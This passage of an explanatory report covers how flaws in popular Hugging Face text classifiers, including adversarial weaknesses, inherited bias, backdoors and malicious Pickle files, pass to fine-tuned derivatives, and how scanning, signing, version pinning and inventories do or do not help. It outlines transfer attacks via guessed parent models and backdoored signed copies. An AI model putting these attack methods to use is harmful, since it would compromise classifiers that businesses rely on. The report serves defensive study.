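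Guessing the parent is easier if the private classifier was built directly from a base encoder, as most public ones seem to have been. The attacker could build classifiers from BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, look for altered texts that all three misclassify, and try those on the target. Altered texts that work on one classifier often work on unrelated ones too, so this could succeed even without the right parent. An attacker who can send the target thousands of messages and see how it classifies them doesn't need a parent model.

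People can trigger an accidental flaw without meaning to. If a company fine-tunes the SST-2 classifier and the new model keeps the original's bias against sentences that mention Afghanistan, customers will trigger that bias by writing about the country.

Many of these classifiers would be easy to fool even if they had inherited nothing. In the SST-2 example, an ordinary text fools about 80 of the 137 derivatives, and one that fooled the parent fools about 28 more. Without a control classifier, it isn't clear how much of that difference comes from inheritance. A company that switched to a different parent would avoid only the failures inherited from the old one.

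## Does popularity also make flaws easier to find and repair?

Popularity makes flaws easier to find, because a small team can test the few classifiers that most people download. It helps much less with repair. A corrected classifier can reach people who load the latest version, but it does not change models that people have already fine-tuned from the faulty one.

### How far would 46 tests go?

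Testing the 46 most downloaded text classifiers would have covered 94.85% of classifier downloads in the January 2024 census. Qin and colleagues ran 2,400 attacks on each of 20 models, or 48,000 in total, not counting repeats. At that rate, testing 46 models would take about 110,000 attacks. Their 20 models probably included the CardiffNLP sentiment classifier, and if so, they accounted for about 27% of all classifier downloads.

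The same 46 tests would cover derivatives much less well. The ten most reused parents account for only 30.93% of the 1,274 pairs in which one text classifier was fine-tuned from another. Nine of the ten are among the 46 most downloaded, and those nine have 362 derivatives, or 28% of the total.

The other 37 classifiers in the top 46 may have derivatives too. The census figures put a limit on how many:

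- Outside the top ten, 445 parents share 880 derivatives.
- At most 37 of these parents are in the top 46. The remaining 408 have at least one derivative each, which leaves no more than 472 for the 37.
- The top 46 therefore have at most 362 + 472 = 834 derivatives, or 65%.

| Classifiers tested | Share of downloads | Share of derivatives whose parent is tested |
|---|---|---|
| 46 most downloaded | 95% | 28% to 65% |
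| 10 most reused as parents | 26% | 31% |

Even these shares overstate how much has been tested, because a derivative may have lost some of its parent's flaws and gained others that a test of the parent wouldn't find. Most of the Hub's classifiers also seem to be fine-tuned directly from base encoders, which have no labels to test.

Qin and colleagues point out that texts that fool a parent model can be used both to strengthen models and to attack the parent's derivatives. If a researcher publishes such texts, the parent's publisher may be able to respond, but the owners of derivatives may never hear about them.

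A well-known flaw can also go unrepaired. On the model card, Hugging Face describes the SST-2 classifier's bias against sentences about Afghanistan, but people who download the classifier still get the bias.

### What a fix does for three users

Suppose a shop, a bank and a newspaper all use the same sentiment classifier. Its publisher then retrains it to remove a bias and uploads the new weights to the classifier's existing page.

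The shop's program loads the classifier by name. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the software fetches the latest version by default, so the shop gets the fix the next time its program checks for changes. It also gets any new mistakes, since retraining can change how the classifier labels texts unrelated to the bias.

The bank's code specifies a commit, one exact saved state of the model's files. The program will keep loading the biased weights until someone at the bank changes that code.

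The newspaper has fine-tuned its own copy, which the publisher can't change. To benefit from the fix, the newspaper would have to fine-tune the corrected parent on its own data and test the result again. That may be impossible if it has lost the data.

The fix may not reach the shop. In its *Models Frequently Asked Questions*, Hugging Face asks publishers to put weights trained on a different dataset on a new page, so a publisher who removes a bias by changing the training data might release the corrected classifier under a new name. The publisher can add a link to the new model, which Hugging Face displays as a banner on the old page, but the shop's program only requests files and would keep loading the old model.

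| User | Fix on the same page | Fix under a new name | Attacker replaces the weights on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, loads the latest version | gets the fix | keeps the flaw | gets the attacker's weights |
| Bank, fixed the version | keeps the flaw | keeps the flaw | keeps the original weights |
| Newspaper, fine-tuned a copy | keeps any inherited flaw | keeps any inherited flaw | keeps its own weights |

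Fixing the version means the bank keeps getting the same files, which protects it from tampering but also blocks the repair. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, has a rule (*B615*) that flags any download from the Hub that doesn't name a commit. A version label such as "v1.0" isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the page could attach the label to different files.

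*LLM Code Smells* (2026) also recommends fixed versions, because otherwise a model's behaviour can change even when nobody has changed the program that uses it. It advises developers to update versions through a controlled process. For the bank, that would mean checking regularly for new versions and testing each one before switching. This takes staff time, and Yasmin and colleagues found that few projects specify a version at all.

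Developers who pin ordinary software libraries to specific versions have the same problem, but tools such as Dependabot and pip-audit alert them when a version they use has a known flaw. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) concludes that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or aren't mature.

### Who warns the owners of derivatives?

Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models on the Hub that the security company Protect AI had flagged, for example because loading their files could run harmful code. They found 3,757 of them (22%) named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Publishers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivatives, and only 43 of those derivatives were also flagged.

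The most widely used flagged model, apart from ones meant for testing, was distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier. It had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 apps on the Hub. Only four of its 24 fine-tunes had moved to the safer safetensors format. Most of the 24 had no scan results, so their users would have had to look at the original model's page to find the warning.

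A flagged file isn't necessarily malicious, and Nguyen and colleagues may have overstated some of the risk. They examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a potentially risky way and judged 553 unsafe. They counted a program as unsafe if it used Hugging Face's standard loading function without requiring safetensors. But according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, that function chooses safetensors by default when the model's folder has it, so some of these programs may have loaded a safe file.

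For now, someone who finds a flaw in a parent model can look up its tagged derivatives and write to their publishers. That would be feasible for the 141 fine-tunes listed under the SST-2 classifier, but it would miss untagged derivatives and any that companies keep private. Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable records of model flaws, which the Hub and other tools could automatically pass on to derivatives and the products that use them.

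Another possibility is to patch derivatives directly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch that people can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. The patch is meant to restore safety behaviour that text generators lose in fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that a similar patch could repair a classifier's wrong labels.

### Protection for files and protection for weights

Most of the available protections guard against malicious code or tampering, so they would not block a classifier that its publisher had unknowingly trained to be biased.

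| Measure | Faults in files | Faults in weights |
|---|---|---|
| File scanning | finds some malicious code | doesn't check how the model labels text |
| Safetensors | keeps code out of the weights file | stores a bias or backdoor unchanged |
| Signing | reveals changes made after signing | reveals changed weights, but not faults that were already there |
| Component inventory | can help trace affected products | can help trace derivatives if it names the parent |

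Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time a publisher changes a model, according to *Malware Scanning*. The Hub also shows scan results from outside companies, including JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025).

Some files still have no valid scan result from the Hub. *DITTO* (2026), by Qiaolin Qin, Wanpeng Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2024 census, examined 10,023 popular repositories from the year to June 2026. These contained 9,544 files that used Pickle, one of the older formats that can carry malicious code, and 685 of those files (7%) had no valid result.

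Scanners also make mistakes in both directions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compared several on the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless files:

| Scanner | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan, which the Hub uses | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |
| ModelShield, the paper's own tool | 37 | 0 |

Some of the files that ModelShield missed did nothing malicious when they ran. PickleScan's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the sample, since it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless files here but 25% of 706 harmless models in the *DITTO* study. If a quarter of harmless models trigger warnings, users may start to ignore them.

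A "Safe" label on the Hub can also be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test files that the Hub labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. The Hub should have shown that it had no result for these files.

With Safetensors, users don't have to guess whether a weights file contains malicious code, but 9.3% of the repositories in the *DITTO* study still used Pickle. The study sampled only recent repositories, so the share could be quite different among the older classifiers that lead the download rankings.

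A publisher can sign a model so that users can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The signature covers a list of all the model's files (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA uses the format for every model it hosts in its own catalogue.

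When researchers studied signing on the Hub for *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), publishers could sign their changes, but Hugging Face didn't publish the keys that outsiders needed to verify the signatures themselves. So the researchers had to rely on what the site displayed.

A parent model's signature also can't be used to verify a derivative. The signature depends on a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that the hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. Even a compressed copy needs a new signature, usually from someone else. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that this person could sign a backdoored copy and the signature would still be valid, because the two signatures don't link the copy to the original. It recommends that whoever makes the copy also sign a list of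 the exact inputs, so that others can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, such as its parent model, datasets and licence. A company with complete inventories could search them for a flawed parent. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found an average completeness score of 54 out of 100 (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*).

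That score overstates how well the models are documented, because about 20 of the points come from basic fields, such as a serial number, that every generated inventory had. Coverage of the information that belongs on a model card averaged only 19.5%. Datasets were listed for 39% of models, and just 211 models had a description that the researchers counted as meaningful. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so an inventory that names the wrong dataset scores the same as one that names the right one.

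### What can someone fine-tuning a model do?

A developer who fine-tunes a classifier can test it against its parent before using it:

1. Collect several hundred texts of the kind the new classifier will handle, and keep those that both models label correctly.
2. Alter the texts until the parent gets them wrong. OpenAttack, the free toolkit that Qin and colleagues used, automates this.
3. Read the altered texts and discard any whose meaning has changed.
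4. Give the rest to the derivative and count its mistakes.
5. Attack the derivative directly as well, since it may have weaknesses that its parent doesn't.

A measured failure rate of 50% could easily be off by 10 percentage points in a test of 100 texts, and by about 5 points in a test of 400. Either test could reveal a serious weakness, but neither could reliably detect a change as small as the 3-point average rise that Turbal and colleagues found after an extra round of fine-tuning.

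If the parent and derivative have different labels, the developer can count how often an alteration changes the derivative's answer. To look for bias, the developer can change only the country or group named in a sentence and compare the scores. Adding varied examples about those groups to the fine-tuning data may reduce the bias, because Steed and colleagues found that the parent's bias persisted when the data lacked such examples.

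None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Choosing a parent model from a trusted publisher and pinning its version makes a backdoor less likely but can't rule one out.

Developers can also try to make the derivative more robust. Qin and colleagues suggest adding altered texts to the training data, but they didn't test this. More drastic retraining seems to reduce accuracy more. Retraining with Cohen and colleagues' misspelled words left accuracy on ordinary texts almost unchanged, while the settings that weakened Kurita and colleagues' sentiment backdoor lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and Pal and Tople's much higher learning rate lowered it by 22.

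Adding misspelled words therefore seems easy enough to try, but it may not help against other attacks. For example, Fazla and colleagues' word changes still fooled a classifier trained on altered texts.

Qin and colleagues also suggest training a second classifier to detect altered texts before they reach the first. This leaves the first classifier's accuracy unchanged, but the detector will sometimes flag ordinary texts. If it flagged 1% of them, a company that labels ten million ordinary messages a day would have to review or reject 100,000 of them a day.
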